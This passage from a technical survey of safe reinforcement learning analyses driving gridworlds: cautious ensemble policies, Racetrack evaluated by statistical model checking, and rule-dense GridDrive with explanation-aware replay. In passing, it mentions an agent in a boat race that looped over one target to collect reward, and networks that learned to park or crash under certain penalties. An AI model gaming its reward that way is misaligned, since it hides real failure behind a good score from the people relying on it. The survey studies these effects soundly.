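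The published comparison also lacks a measure of progress alongside these three. The cautious policies have a reason to keep moving, because every model learned that driving on a clear road earns points, but they may still have covered much less distance than they could have. The researchers could have scored driving on the novel road with the ordinary reward function while hiding it from the agent, as Leike and colleagues did with their performance functions, and compared the result with the best possible score.

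The five runs all use the same 2,000 networks and differ only in the order in which the algorithm draws them. They show that the order hardly matters, but they don't settle how reliable the effect is, because they don't test whether it would hold if the networks were designed differently.

### Caution depends on how the models generalise

The result depends on some of the networks predicting a penalty for obstacles in lanes. If none did, even the 1-of-20 policy would have no reason to avoid them. Robustness would also add little if nearly all the networks predicted a penalty, because the 20-of-20 policy would then avoid obstacles too. In the one-step example, the 1-of-20 rule and the plain average lead to different choices only when the share of pessimistic models is between about 1% and 17%. Mohammedalamen and colleagues don't report this share for their trained networks, although they could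 have measured it by checking each network's prediction.

A footnote in the 2021 version warns against equating caution with robustness to epistemic uncertainty, because a robust policy is cautious only if the agent's belief is uncertain about the right things. For example, in one image-classification task, an agent could name the digit in a picture or choose a help action with a small, constant average reward. When the researchers trained the reward models on only 1% of the digit pictures, lowering $k$ no longer made the agent ask for help with unfamiliar images. The models had too little training data to predict consistently that help was reliable, so no option looked safe to the agent. With 10% of the data, lowering $k$ again made the agent ask for help.

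An agent needs to know a lot about what is safe before uncertainty can lead it to act more safely. In the driving gridworld, the networks could learn from every familiar transition, so uncertainty was unlikely to mislead the agent. A driver trained on a small sample of trips might be uncertain about clear roads as well as obstacles, and the worst models could then lead it to drive almost anywhere.

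The novelty on the road is also fairly mild, because the agent already knows obstacles and lanes and only has to deal with the two together. A new kind of object would have no layer of its own in the picture, and nothing in the training data would suggest a penalty for it. The experiment doesn't include a harmless novelty either, such as a shadow across a lane, so it doesn't show whether the agent would brake or swerve unnecessarily.

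### What the agent knows in advance

Because the algorithm uses the true transition probabilities, the agent knows before it sets off how often obstacles will appear in the lanes. It can slow down on an empty road because it expects them. A driver who had only ever seen obstacles beside the road wouldn't expect them in the lanes and would start out at full speed. The experiment tests whether an agent prepares sensibly for an event it expects but whose penalty it doesn't know, which is a narrower skill than coping with surprise.

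The assumption that the transitions are known is hard to remove. Mohammedalamen and colleagues write that if the transitions were uncertain too, a sound algorithm would apparently have to search policies that depend on the whole history of states. Even on this small road, the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the drive.

The method is also hard to scale because the implementation is tabular (it stores a separate entry for every state and action) and relies on exact evaluation. The 2025 version says that the computation needed for ensembles grows with the number of models and iterations, "not with the size of the state space". That may be true of the ensemble itself, but the exact evaluation has to go through every state. The researchers suggest replacing the tables with neural networks and estimating the worst case approximately, as others have done with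 CFR in games. They also note that evaluation could remain exact with less computation if they calculated once how often the policy visits each state and reused those frequencies for all 20 reward models.

### A guarantee that doesn't reach 100 iterations

The original k-of-N algorithm worked only for tasks that end after a fixed number of decisions. Mohammedalamen and colleagues extended it to endless tasks such as the road, and proved that its policies come close to the best k-of-N policy if it runs for long enough. After $T$ iterations, with probability at least $1-p$, the best policy so far falls short by at most

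$$\varepsilon = \frac{2U\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}} + 4U\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/p)}{T}},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $U$ is a bound on the size of the rewards. They scale returns to lie between $-U$ and $U$, so no two policies can differ by more than $2U$.

With five actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and 100 iterations, the first term of the bound alone is about $45U$, so the guarantee rules nothing out. That term falls below $2U$ only after 50,000 iterations, and drawing 20 fresh models per iteration would require a million networks. The theorem also applies to the best policy in the sequence or one picked at random, but the experiment uses the last one.

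Bounds like this are often very loose. The researchers report that the value of the policy levelled off quickly, with little variation between runs, which is a better reason to believe that 100 iterations were enough. The theorem does show that the method is sound in principle for endless tasks.

### No rival method on the road

The researchers didn't run any other safe-learning method on the road. The only policies without built-in caution are the 20-of-20 policies, which average over many networks. No policy followed a single network's predictions, the ordinary approach the paper sets out to criticise.

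Mohammedalamen and colleagues reply that the obvious alternatives solve different problems, and their argument seems convincing. A constrained MDP needs somebody to define the cost. If the designer counts every obstacle as a cost, the agent already has the answer to the experiment's question. If the agent has to learn the cost from the familiar world, it still has no information about the cost of unfamiliar obstacles.

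Mohammedalamen and colleagues make a similar argument about methods that guard against unlucky returns. An agent trained with such a method only in the familiar world would encounter no bad luck on the road to guard against. They cite 2022 work by Ying and colleagues, which optimised CVaR over the returns in one fixed training environment. Mohammedalamen and colleagues interpret this work as producing little caution when the environment changed.

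Other methods detect unfamiliar situations and switch to a safe action. The difficulty, according to Mohammedalamen and colleagues, is that somebody has to supply that action. Liaw and Plaut, in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a setting where this is easy because the agent can always abstain. On the Alberta road, the natural candidate is to brake whenever the picture is unfamiliar. But at speeds 2 and 3 braking never prevents a collision with a visible obstacle, so the car would drive over the first one it saw in its lane. If it later stopped with another obstacle in view, the picture would stay unfamiliar and the car would never move again.

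These replies don't cover methods that use the same ensemble in a simpler way. A designer could lower each predicted reward in proportion to how much the networks disagree about it, and then compute an ordinary policy. The 2021 version lists several other algorithms that could replace k-of-N CFR. Without a comparison to such alternatives, the experiment supports combining an ensemble with some pessimistic rule, but it can't show that this particular rule matters.

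### Later work on rewards that the agent can't see

Two members of the Alberta group have since studied missing rewards more generally, using monitored MDPs. In a monitored MDP, actions still have rewards, but the agent doesn't always observe them. This can happen when a human observer is unavailable or a sensor has failed. The novel road is an extreme case, in which the agent observes no rewards at all.

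Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, let the agent learn a reward model where it can observe rewards and apply the model where it can't. They report near-optimal policies in environments that are formally defined as unsolvable. They also found that agents sometimes generalised too far and behaved badly, and they propose a cautious method that uses uncertainty about rewards to reduce this. Generalisation can also help or harm in the driving experiment, since a network may carry the obstacle penalty over to the road, or carry over the reward for speed and ignore the obstacle.

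Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, rely less on generalisation. Their algorithm ensures that the agent finds the rewards it can observe. For rewards it can never observe, the algorithm converges to a minimax-optimal policy, which has the best worst-case outcome. They tested it on more than four dozen benchmarks and found that it converged faster than earlier algorithms. On the Alberta road, an agent of this kind would presumably assume the largest possible penalty for hitting an obstacle in a lane, whether or not any network in an ensemble predicted one. It would therefore avoid a plastic bag as carefully as a concrete block.

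## Racetrack, a grid with momentum, walls and unreliable controls

On the Alberta road, every action takes effect, and the agent is uncertain only about the penalty for an obstacle it has never hit. In Racetrack, the agent can learn the whole track and all the rewards during training, but each action has a chance of doing nothing, so a car that needs to brake may carry on at full speed. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and the agent has to allow for it by leaving room or driving more slowly.

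### Position, velocity and a chance of failure

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game in which players steer a car across a grid from a start line to a finish line without hitting a wall. *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming* (Barto, Bradtke and Singh, 1995) used it to study learning methods that calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Sutton and Barto later adapted it as a programming exercise. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) tested neural networks on three of the maps from the 1995 paper.

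The state consists of the car's position $(x, y)$ and its velocity $(d_x, d_y)$, the number of cells it moves in each direction per step. An action adds −1, 0 or 1 to each part of the velocity, which gives nine actions:

$$d_x' = d_x + a_x, \qquad d_y' = d_y + a_y, \qquad x' = x + d_x', \qquad y' = y + d_y'$$

The new velocity applies in the same step, whereas on the Alberta road braking only reduces the distance moved in later steps. If the action fails, the car moves at its previous velocity. A failure cancels both parts of the action, so an agent that tries to brake and swerve at once does neither.

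Versions of the problem differ in how often actions fail. In Sutton and Barto's exercise, an action fails 10% of the time. Gros and colleagues, who describe the failures as a slippery road, mostly use 20%. The exercise also limits each velocity component to between 0 and 4 and doesn't allow both to be zero away from the start line, so the car can't reverse or stop. In Gros and colleagues' version, it can do both.

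A car can also hit a wall partway through a step. The model rounds the straight line between the old and new positions to a series of cells and checks each one for a wall. Gros and colleagues point out that earlier models checked only as many points as the number of columns the car crossed. If a car moved one column across and four rows up, those models checked only the last point, so the car could pass through a wall in the three rows between, and a safety test would miss the crash. In the corrected model, the number of points checked is the larger of the column and row distances.

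### How much room a failed brake needs

Suppose a car drives straight towards a wall at speed 4, with six free cells in between. If every action works, the agent brakes to 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the car moves three cells, then two, then one. It stops in the last free cell.

Now suppose the first braking action fails. The car stays at speed 4 and moves four cells instead of three, which leaves two free cells. The next braking action works and reduces the speed to 3, but the car hits the wall in that step.

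To survive this failure, the car needs four more free cells, or ten in total. From speed $v$, the stopping distance is $v(v-1)/2$ without a failure and $v(v+1)/2$ when the first action fails. The second formula also gives the stopping distance on the Alberta road, because a failed first action has the same effect as a one-step braking delay. Failures at lower speeds add less distance, so four extra cells are enough for any single failure.

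However, several actions can fail during the same stop. The table gives the chance that a car at speed 4 hits the wall if the agent only brakes.

| Free cells ahead | 10% of actions fail | 20% fail | 50% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34% | 59% | 94% |
| 10 | 5% | 19% | 73% |
| 14 | 0.7% | 5% | 49% |

With six free cells, the car stops only if all four actions work. At 20% noise, the probability of that is $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. The figures overstate the danger on an open track, where the agent could also turn away, but they are about right for a dead end.

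Driving more slowly helps more than leaving extra room. At 50% noise with ten free cells, a car has about a 5% chance of crashing at speed 2 and a 73% chance at speed 4. An exercise from Stanford CS221, an introductory AI course, isolates this problem on a one-dimensional road where only the brakes are unreliable and a car that drives past its destination earns nothing.

### The price of a crash

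In Sutton and Barto's exercise, the agent loses one point per step until it crosses the finish line. If the car hits the edge of the track, it goes back to a random cell on the start line with zero velocity, and the race continues. The penalty for a crash is therefore the time the agent needs to drive the same stretch again.

This makes crashes cheap near the start and expensive near the finish. Suppose a good driver needs 20 steps for the whole track, and a risky line through a corner would save one step. A crash uses up one step and leaves another 20 to drive, for a total of 21. With 18 steps to go on the cautious line, the risky line takes 17 steps if it succeeds, so it is worthwhile up to a crash probability $p$ that satisfies

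$$17(1-p) + 21p = 18,$$

which gives $p = 1/4$. With only two steps to go, the same calculation gives 1/20.

Gros and colleagues instead end the drive when the car hits a wall. Their agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal and loses between 20 and 50 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.99 and no penalty per step. The table compares the crash probabilities at which saving one step breaks even, assuming that any crash happens immediately.

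| Crash rule | 18 steps to go | 2 steps to go |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the start, −1 per step | 25% | 5% |
| Drive ends, −20 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Drive ends, −50 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

Ending the drive after a crash sharply lowers the break-even probability, as it would on the Alberta road, and here the size of the penalty hardly matters. Even without any penalty, the break-even probability would be 1%, because a crash forfeits the 100 points for reaching the goal, while saving a step raises their discounted value by only about 1%.

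The crash rule also affects how researchers can measure safety. Under the restart rule, even a reckless driver usually reaches the finish eventually, so researchers have to count crashes. If a crash ends the drive, they can use the probability of reaching the finish as a measure of safety.

Gros and colleagues found that with larger crash penalties, their networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, so raising the penalty to eliminate risk-taking can also keep the agent from reaching the goal. If reaching the goal is worth about 80 points after discounting and a crash subtracts 50, an agent has to succeed in at least 38% of its attempts to do better than standing still, which scores zero. With a penalty of 500, it would have to succeed in 86%. A network rarely reaches the goal early in training, so at that stage it scores better by standing still.

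With smaller penalties, the networks tended to crash quickly. This is probably a side effect of how they learn rather than a result of the rewards alone, since a crash still earns less than standing still.

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2023) discourages parking directly by deducting 5 points whenever the agent chooses not to accelerate and the car stays where it is. A crash loses 50 points, so after discounting, a car that stands still for eleven steps loses more than one that drives into a wall. The researchers chose these values because they produced good training results, and they treat the reward as a stand-in for the probability of reaching the goal. Rewarding that probability directly would mean giving one point at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and on a large map the agent would receive that point too rarely for the network to learn from it.

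### Estimating risk by simulated driving

The training reward is only a stand-in, so a high return doesn't establish that a policy is safe. Gros and colleagues therefore evaluate the trained network separately, with a method they call deep statistical model checking.

They trained the networks with deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return of every action and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, had compared this approach with training networks to imitate example drives, and the networks trained by reinforcement learning drove better. The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 64 units. Their 15 inputs are the car's position and velocity, the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and three measures of the distance to the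 goal, so the agent doesn't have to recognise walls in an image.

The evaluation treats the network as a black box and works as follows:

1. The program places the car at rest in one cell of the map.
2. At each step, it passes the current state to the network and takes the action that the network picks.
3. It decides at random whether the action fails, and moves the car.
4. The drive ends when the car reaches the goal or hits a wall, or after 10,000 steps.
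5. The program repeats the drive until it can estimate the probability of reaching the goal, or of crashing, accurately enough. It then moves on to the next cell.

Simulating whole drives matters because many methods for verifying neural networks analyse one decision at a time. In the example with six free cells, braking is the right choice at every step, so if the car hits the wall, the agent made its mistake earlier, by approaching at speed 4. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) states more generally that correctness depends on a policy's repeated interaction with its environment, which goes beyond classical neural network verification.

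Gros and colleagues required each estimate to have less than a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01. By the usual formula for estimating a proportion, this takes about 9,600 drives if the true probability is one half, but about 1,800 if it is 95%. In practice, too, barely trained networks, which nearly always crash, and well-trained networks, which nearly always arrive, took less time to evaluate than those in between.

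An accuracy of 0.01 is enough to find a corner where half the drives end in a wall, but not to distinguish a crash chance of one in a thousand from zero. Showing with 95% confidence that crashes happen less than once in a million drives would take about three million drives without a crash. The confidence level applies to each cell separately, so on a map with several hundred free cells, a few estimates may well be off by more than 0.01.

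The method's main advantage is that the number of drives doesn't depend much on the size of the map. Gros and colleagues enlarged one track until the model had almost 150 million states. Computing time per start cell grew only in line with the map size, mainly because each drive took longer. Covering every cell still took a lot of computation, and the whole scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing.

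### Where the networks crashed

With 20% noise, the network with the highest return on Barto-small, the smallest map, had a crash probability below 0.1 from most cells. The highest-return networks on the larger Barto-big and on Ring, a circular track, had crash probabilities above 0.5 across significant parts of their maps. The risk generally increased with distance from the goal, because a longer drive has more opportunities for an action to fail at a bad moment. The networks also had local weaknesses, such as at a left turn shortly before the finish on Barto-small.

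A crash probability of 0.5 could mean that the network drives badly or that the noise makes the track that dangerous for any driver. To tell which, Gros and colleagues calculated the best achievable probability of reaching the goal on Barto-big, using an exact method that goes through every state. This was part of a stress test that raised the noise from 20% to 50% without retraining the network. Even the best possible policy didn't always reach the goal, but the network matched it only near the finish line and did much worse elsewhere.

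The stress test is a case of distributional shift. The network had learned how much room to leave when one action in five fails, which isn't enough when half of them fail. In the braking example, the chance of crashing for a car at speed 4 with ten free cells would rise from 19% to 73%. The network has no input for the noise level, so it can't adjust its speed to a more slippery road.

Gros and colleagues also wrote a simple driver by hand that brakes if a wall is near and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. Its chance of reaching the goal was only moderately lower than the best networks'. They used it mainly to compare computing times, but it is also a useful baseline because it shows that the deep learning method added less safety than one might expect.

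### What the average return hid

The clearest failure came from training a network for longer. On Barto-big, the average return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes and was highest at the end. The later network was more likely to reach the goal across the map as a whole, but in one area near the start its probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25. An engineer who had only the learning curve would choose the later network and miss this drop.

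An average can easily hide a change like this. If the probability of reaching the goal falls from 75% to 25% in one cell out of twenty and rises by three percentage points in all the others, the average still goes up slightly. Training drives began at random cells all over the map, so a bad area near the start line had little effect on the average, even though every drive in an actual race would begin near it.

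The choice of starting points caused a different problem on Ring, where a car can reach the goal by two routes. Gros and colleagues trained one network only from the start line and another from random cells. The network trained from the start line first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes, by the lower route. Training then kept reinforcing that route, and the network never learned to drive on the upper part of the track. The other network reached the goal soon after training began, because some of its drives started nearby, and it learned to drive on most of the map.

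The learning curves didn't show this difference either. The two average returns aren't comparable, because drives from random cells are shorter on average, so discounting reduces their reward less. The first network has no useful training experience in the upper part of the track, but this matters only if the car starts somewhere other than the start line or something pushes it off its usual route.

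Evaluating every cell also leaves a gap, because all the simulated drives begin at rest. The method tests a fast approach to a corner only if the policy itself reaches that speed on the way. This is reasonable for a car that always starts from a standstill, but it gives little evidence of what the network would do if it took over a car already moving at speed 4.

### Training more where the car fails

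Once researchers know where a network fails, they can train it more in those places. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* automates this. The agent first trains for 10,000 episodes. The program then evaluates the network from every free cell, adjusts the training, and trains the agent for another 10,000 episodes. It does this ten times, for a total of 110,000 episodes.

The first of two methods changes where the training drives begin. If $E(c)$ is the estimated probability of reaching the goal from cell $c$, the next drive starts there with a probability proportional to

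$$1 - E(c) + 0.2.$$

A cell with a 20% success rate gets a weight of 1.0 and one with a 90% success rate gets 0.3, so the agent starts from the first cell more than three times as often. Because of the added 0.2, the agent still sometimes starts from cells it has mastered, which makes it less likely to forget them.

Deep Q-learning stores past steps and trains the network on random samples of them. The second method leaves the starting points unchanged but samples a step more often if it belongs to a drive that began in a bad cell. Both methods can use the expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, instead of the probability of reaching the goal.

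The researchers tested the two methods on Barto-big and on two new maps, Maze and River, with dead ends where the car has to move away from the goal before approaching it. They set the noise to 50% on Barto-big and River and to 10% on Maze, whose long, narrow paths are already difficult.

When the evaluation used the expected return, the variance of the return between start cells fell by up to about 40% compared with ordinary deep Q-learning, most clearly on Maze. The average return rose slightly, so the agent did not reduce the variance by getting worse in the easy cells. On River, the training records confirm that the agent spent more time in the difficult areas.

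When the evaluation used the probability of reaching the goal, that probability rose on Maze and River, and the gains were mostly larger in the dead ends. It didn't rise on Barto-big, which *DSMC Evaluation Stages* attributes to the simpler layout. This is a little disappointing, because Barto-big was the map on which extra training had created a dangerous area near the start. The Barto-big result is also an average over the whole map, and an average had previously hidden that dangerous area. The paper gives separate results for difficult areas only on Maze and River.

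The benefit also depended on the learning algorithm. With a variant of deep Q-learning that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, average performance across the Maze map barely changed, but performance in the difficult areas improved. A2C, which learns a policy directly, could solve Maze only from cells near the goal. Evaluation stages enlarged that area, but A2C still failed from most of the map.

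All of these comparisons use the best result from several training runs, so they show what the methods can achieve but not how often. This is a serious omission for a safety method, because an engineer who trains a network once needs to know how bad an unlucky run could be.

Unlike a shield, evaluation stages don't limit how often the agent crashes during training. They also require a simulator that can start the car in many places, so they can't be applied directly to a task with a single starting state.

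### Testing without a formal model

According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), the original form of deep statistical model checking needs a formal model of the task that a computer can run. Such a model is easy to write for Racetrack because the rules fit on a page and the maps differ only in the arrangement of cells. Most simulators, however, exist only as ordinary program code, without such a model.

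In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues remove this requirement with a tool that works through Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning agents and simulated environments. They criticise the common practice of judging agents by their training curves alone, and the results from Barto-big and Ring support this criticism. However, without a formal model, researchers cannot calculate the best possible policy exactly. They can still estimate how often the agent crashes, but cannot determine how many of those crashes were avoidable.

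In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues extend their training method with state restoration, which puts the simulator back into a state from an earlier drive so that training can continue from there. This could help with tasks that have only one starting state, and it would let an agent practise a corner at the speed at which it actually arrives. Scherer (2025), in a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, notes that researchers had so far demonstrated the approach only in discrete settings, where states and actions come in separate steps, as they do on a grid.

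## GridDrive, where the speed limit depends on many rules

The hazard in GridDrive is breaking a speed limit that changes from cell to cell. There is nothing to hit, unlike in Racetrack, where the hazards are walls. The limit depends on the type of road, the conditions and the vehicle. The agent never sees the limit, so it has to learn the rules by seeing which speeds earn a reward and which end the drive. *Explanation-Aware Experience Replay in Rule-Dense Environments* (Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok, 2021) introduced the grid to study how agents learn long sets of rules with many exceptions.

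### The grid and the vehicle

Each cell in the 15 by 15 grid is a piece of road with a base type, such as motorway, school road or city street. A cell may also have modifiers, such as roadworks, an accident or bad weather. The vehicle has properties too, such as whether it is an emergency, civilian or works vehicle. The program draws new roads and a new vehicle at random for every episode, so the agent can't memorise a map.

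At each step the agent picks one of four directions (north, south, east or west) and a speed above 0 and up to 12. If speeds are whole numbers, this gives 48 actions. The car moves one cell in the chosen direction whatever its speed. A higher speed earns more reward but may break the limit.

Before each move, the agent receives the vehicle's properties, the properties of the neighbouring cells, its own coordinates and a record of the cells it has visited. It can't see roads further away, so it can't plan a route very well, but it has enough information to tell whether its next move is legal. A driver who knew the rules of GridDrive would never have to break one, as long as at least one neighbouring cell allowed some speed, whereas in Racetrack even the best possible policy sometimes hits a wall because an action fails.

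### How a culture sets the limit

Sovrano and colleagues write each rule set as a "culture". *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) proposed this format for turning human regulations into rules that an artificial agent can apply and cite as reasons. A culture is an argumentation framework (a set of arguments and a record of which ones defeat which others) with added checks on whether an argument's conditions are true in a given case.

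The paper illustrates a rule with a penalty for any speed above 50, although speeds in GridDrive stop at 12. If a car reaches 75, the culture returns both the penalty and the reason, which is that 75 is above the limit of 50. Sovrano and colleagues also mention that ambulances are exempt from some rules in an emergency. If this exemption covered the speed rule, it would enter the culture as a second argument, which defeats the first when the vehicle is an ambulance on an emergency call. The ambulance could then drive at 75 without the penalty that a car on the same road would get.

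There are three rule sets. The last column of the table assumes that every property is a simple yes or no.

| Rule set | Road properties | Vehicle properties | Distinct explanations | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Medium | 5 | 2 | 12 | 128 |
| Hard | 9 | 6 | 20 | 32,768 |

The hard set has four times as many explanations as the easy one but about 4,000 times as many combinations of properties. Someone who could read the hard rules would have roughly 20 explanations to learn, while an agent that observes only rewards has to work out which of the 15 properties matter and in which combinations.

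### What a violation really costs

Let $s'$ be the car's speed scaled to lie between 0 and 1, presumably by dividing it by 12. The reward for a step is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 \text{ and the episode ends} & \text{if the car breaks the speed limit} \\ 0 & \text{if it enters a cell it has already visited} \\ s' & \text{if it enters a new cell within the limit.} \end{cases}$$

A revisited cell earns zero, so the agent can't collect reward by moving back and forth between two cells, the way agents in the DeepMind boat race did over one arrow. It can still do this to avoid risk. The car can't stop because every speed is above zero, but an agent that is unsure about all the new cells around it can return to an old one at a speed it knows is legal.

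The penalty of −1 looks small, but most of the loss comes from the end of the episode. Suppose the agent knows that speed 6 is legal in the next cell and thinks that speed 9 may be. These speeds earn 0.5 and 0.75. Let $p$ be the chance that speed 9 breaks the limit, and $W$ the reward the agent expects from the rest of the drive. The two speeds are equally good when

$$0.5 + W = (1-p)(0.75 + W) - p,$$

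which gives

$$p = \frac{0.25}{1.75 + W}.$$

If the drive continued after a violation, $W$ would cancel out and the break-even probability would be $0.25/1.75$, or about 14%. But a violation ends the drive. If the agent expects to visit another 20 new cells at speed 6, $W = 10$ without discounting, and the break-even probability drops to about 2% because the agent would lose 11 points (the penalty and the ten points still to come).

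The loss therefore depends on how well the agent drives. For a beginner that expects to earn only one more point, the break-even probability is 9%. An agent that often breaks rules has little future reward to lose, so it has the weakest reason to be careful.

The reward also treats all violations alike. Driving slightly too fast on an empty motorway and racing past a school both lose the agent one point and end its drive.

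### Replaying experience by its reason

The baseline agent learns by deep Q-learning with an improvement called prioritised experience replay. Instead of sampling the memory of past steps at random, the program favours steps that the network predicted badly. The measure of a bad prediction is the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - Q(s_t, a_t),$$

where $Q$ is the network's estimate of the return. If the network expects a return of 5 from driving at speed 9 past some roadworks, and the drive ends there with −1, the error is −6. The agent will probably replay this step many times. Sovrano and colleagues object that this method responds to the size of the surprise without regard to its cause, so it doesn't necessarily concentrate on exceptions.

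Their alternative is explanation-aware experience replay (XAER). It uses the reasons that the culture supplies:

1. The environment attaches an explanation to the reward for every step, such as the rule that the car broke.
2. The program stores the step in a group with other steps that have the same explanation. If several explanations apply, it chooses the smallest group.
3. To train the network, the program first picks a group, with a probability that grows with the total error of the steps in it.
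4. It then picks steps from that group, again favouring large errors.

The program also gives less weight to steps that it replays unusually often, to limit the bias that this selection causes.

In the GridDrive version, every group gets an equal share of the memory. The example settings in the paper's accompanying code use a memory of 16,384 steps, so with 20 groups, each can hold about 819. If an exception comes up once in a thousand steps, an undivided memory would contain about 16 examples of it, so the grouped memory can keep about 50 times as many. The agent has to drive for much longer to fill the group, and some of its examples will be old, but the rule they illustrate hasn't changed.

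The network never receives the explanations as input, so a designer can change the rules without redesigning the network's inputs, and the trained agent can drive without the culture. Sovrano and colleagues compare the agent to a pupil whose teacher speaks a language the pupil doesn't know but makes a different sound for each kind of mistake.

Sovrano and colleagues tested three ways to form the groups. "How" groups separate steps by whether the agent did better or worse than its recent average, which requires no knowledge of the rules. "Why" groups separate them by the reason for the reward. The third method combines the two, so every reason has one group for good performance and one for bad.

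### The scores

Each agent trained for up to 40 million steps. Sovrano and colleagues divided each agent's learning curve into 20 segments and reported the median reward per episode in the best segment.

| Replay method in GridDrive | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay, no groups | 17.13 | 7.99 | 1.99 |
| How | 14.84 | 7.59 | 1.97 |
| Why | 13.68 | 8.06 | 1.75 |
| How and why | 14.70 | 11.62 | 3.14 |
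| How and why, every group equally likely | 14.88 | 9.21 | 0.95 |

According to the paper's table, the combined method scored 45% more than the baseline on the medium rules and 58% more on the hard ones, but every grouped version did at least 13% worse than the baseline on the easy rules. The paper's text instead gives gains of 57% and 81%, and a loss of only 0.4%. This mismatch remains in the manuscript that Sovrano, Raymond and Prorok (2022) published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*. Either way, the method helped on the two larger rule sets, but if the table is right, the abstract's claim of consistently superior performance is too strong.

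Grouping by reason alone matched the baseline on the medium rules and fell below it on the other two sets. In the version in the last row of the table, the program picked every group equally often, regardless of how much the agent still had to learn from it, and the score on the hard rules fell to less than half the baseline. So replaying rare cases more often isn't enough, and can do harm if the program doesn't stop once the agent has learned them.

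Sovrano and colleagues expected their method to help more when the rules were more complex. The GridDrive scores fit this, but the results are mixed in GraphDrive, a companion environment where the car steers and accelerates continuously along a network of roads under similar rules. With SAC, a learning algorithm for continuous actions, the combined method more than doubled the baseline score on the easy rules (141.11 against 65.90) but raised it by only about a fifth on the hard ones (32.58 against 26.85). With TD3, another such algorithm, the baseline scored about zero on the hard rules, while grouping by reason reached 20.65. The TD3 baseline has identical medians and ranges on the easy and medium rules, which looks like a copying error, so it is hard to tell how TD3's gain changed with complexity.

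The evidence has other weaknesses. The paper reports each agent's best stretch of training, which hides any later decline. The ranges reported with the medians describe the spread within that stretch, so they don't show how much the result would change if the agent were retrained. The scores also come from training rather than separate test drives, so any random actions the agent tried can lower them.

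### Learning the exceptions

A higher score in GridDrive doesn't necessarily mean fewer violations. An agent whose drive ends in a violation with a total of 3.14 earned 4.14 points before the violation, equivalent to about eight new cells at speed 6. If speed 1 is legal everywhere and the episode lasts long enough, a driver could visit 50 new cells at that speed without a violation and earn 4.2 points, more than the best agent on the hard rules. This slow driver would have been a useful baseline, like the simple hand-written driver that Gros and colleagues used in Racetrack.

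Some exceptions also affect the score much more than others. An agent that doesn't know an ambulance may exceed the limit only drives a little slower than it could, earning 0.5 instead of 0.75 for that step in the calculation above, whereas not knowing that roadworks lower the limit ends the drive early. Exceptions like the ambulance's are also harder to discover, because the agent has to try a speed that would end the drive for almost any other vehicle. An agent can therefore score highly without ever learning what an ambulance may do. Every step comes with an explanation, so Sovrano and colleagues could have counted how often the agents broke each rule, but they report only total rewards.

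The results suggest that an agent can do well on a rule set with few exceptions and badly on one with many, even though the grid and the actions are the same. The baseline's score fell from 17.13 to 1.99. We don't know what a perfect driver would score on each set, so some of that drop may reflect lower speed limits in the hard set.

The exceptions are rare but not new to the agents, because each agent drove under the rule set it had trained on, with roads and vehicles from the same random process. So unlike the Alberta road, this experiment doesn't test caution under distributional shift. The designers made the rule sets interchangeable, so a researcher could train an agent on one and then switch to another, but the experiment didn't include such a test.

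### A road without traffic or momentum

No other vehicles or pedestrians move through GridDrive, and the car has no momentum. The agent can drive at speed 12 on a motorway and at speed 1 in the next cell, so it never has to brake early for a school road. It also can't drive too fast for how far it can see, because it only enters cells whose properties it has just received. These simplifications let researchers study the rules by themselves, but they remove the link between speed and stopping distance that makes speed dangerous on the Alberta road and in Racetrack, which GraphDrive partly restores.

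GridDrive also has no harm apart from breaking the rules. A car within the speed limit is perfectly safe there, whereas a driver on a real road can hit somebody at a legal speed.

A designer who already has the rules in a form that a computer can check could simply block illegal speeds, as a shield would, instead of using the replay method. Replay makes more sense when the rules are available during training but not on the road, or when the car can't check an action before taking it.

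### Later work on rules and exceptions

Later research has built on the replay method and the problem of exceptions more than on the grid. *Explanations for Autonomous Agents* (2022), Raymond's doctoral thesis at Cambridge, extends explanation-aware replay to multiple agents that each see only part of their environment and exchange explanations.

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) study cases in which a car has to break a rule in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. They rank the traffic rules in a hierarchy and build it into the reward. They also provide 1,000 unusual scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the agent can reach its goal only by making a controlled exception to the rules. GridDrive can't test this because breaking any rule ends the drive, so an agent never learns that one violation may be better than another.

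The designer writes the exceptions in GridDrive, whereas the system in *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) infers them. It learns social norms as constraints that people can read, penalizes violations in the reward, and can later form exceptions to those constraints.

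## Five-lane driving with harms the reward leaves out

In GridDrive, the designers wrote down every rule, and the reward reflected all of them. But a designer can also leave a harm out of the reward. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) study this problem with a simulated car that earns points for steady driving and loses them for collisions. Wounded animals or people in need of help appear on the road, but the reward has no term for either. The agent has to learn what to do about them from records of human behaviour.

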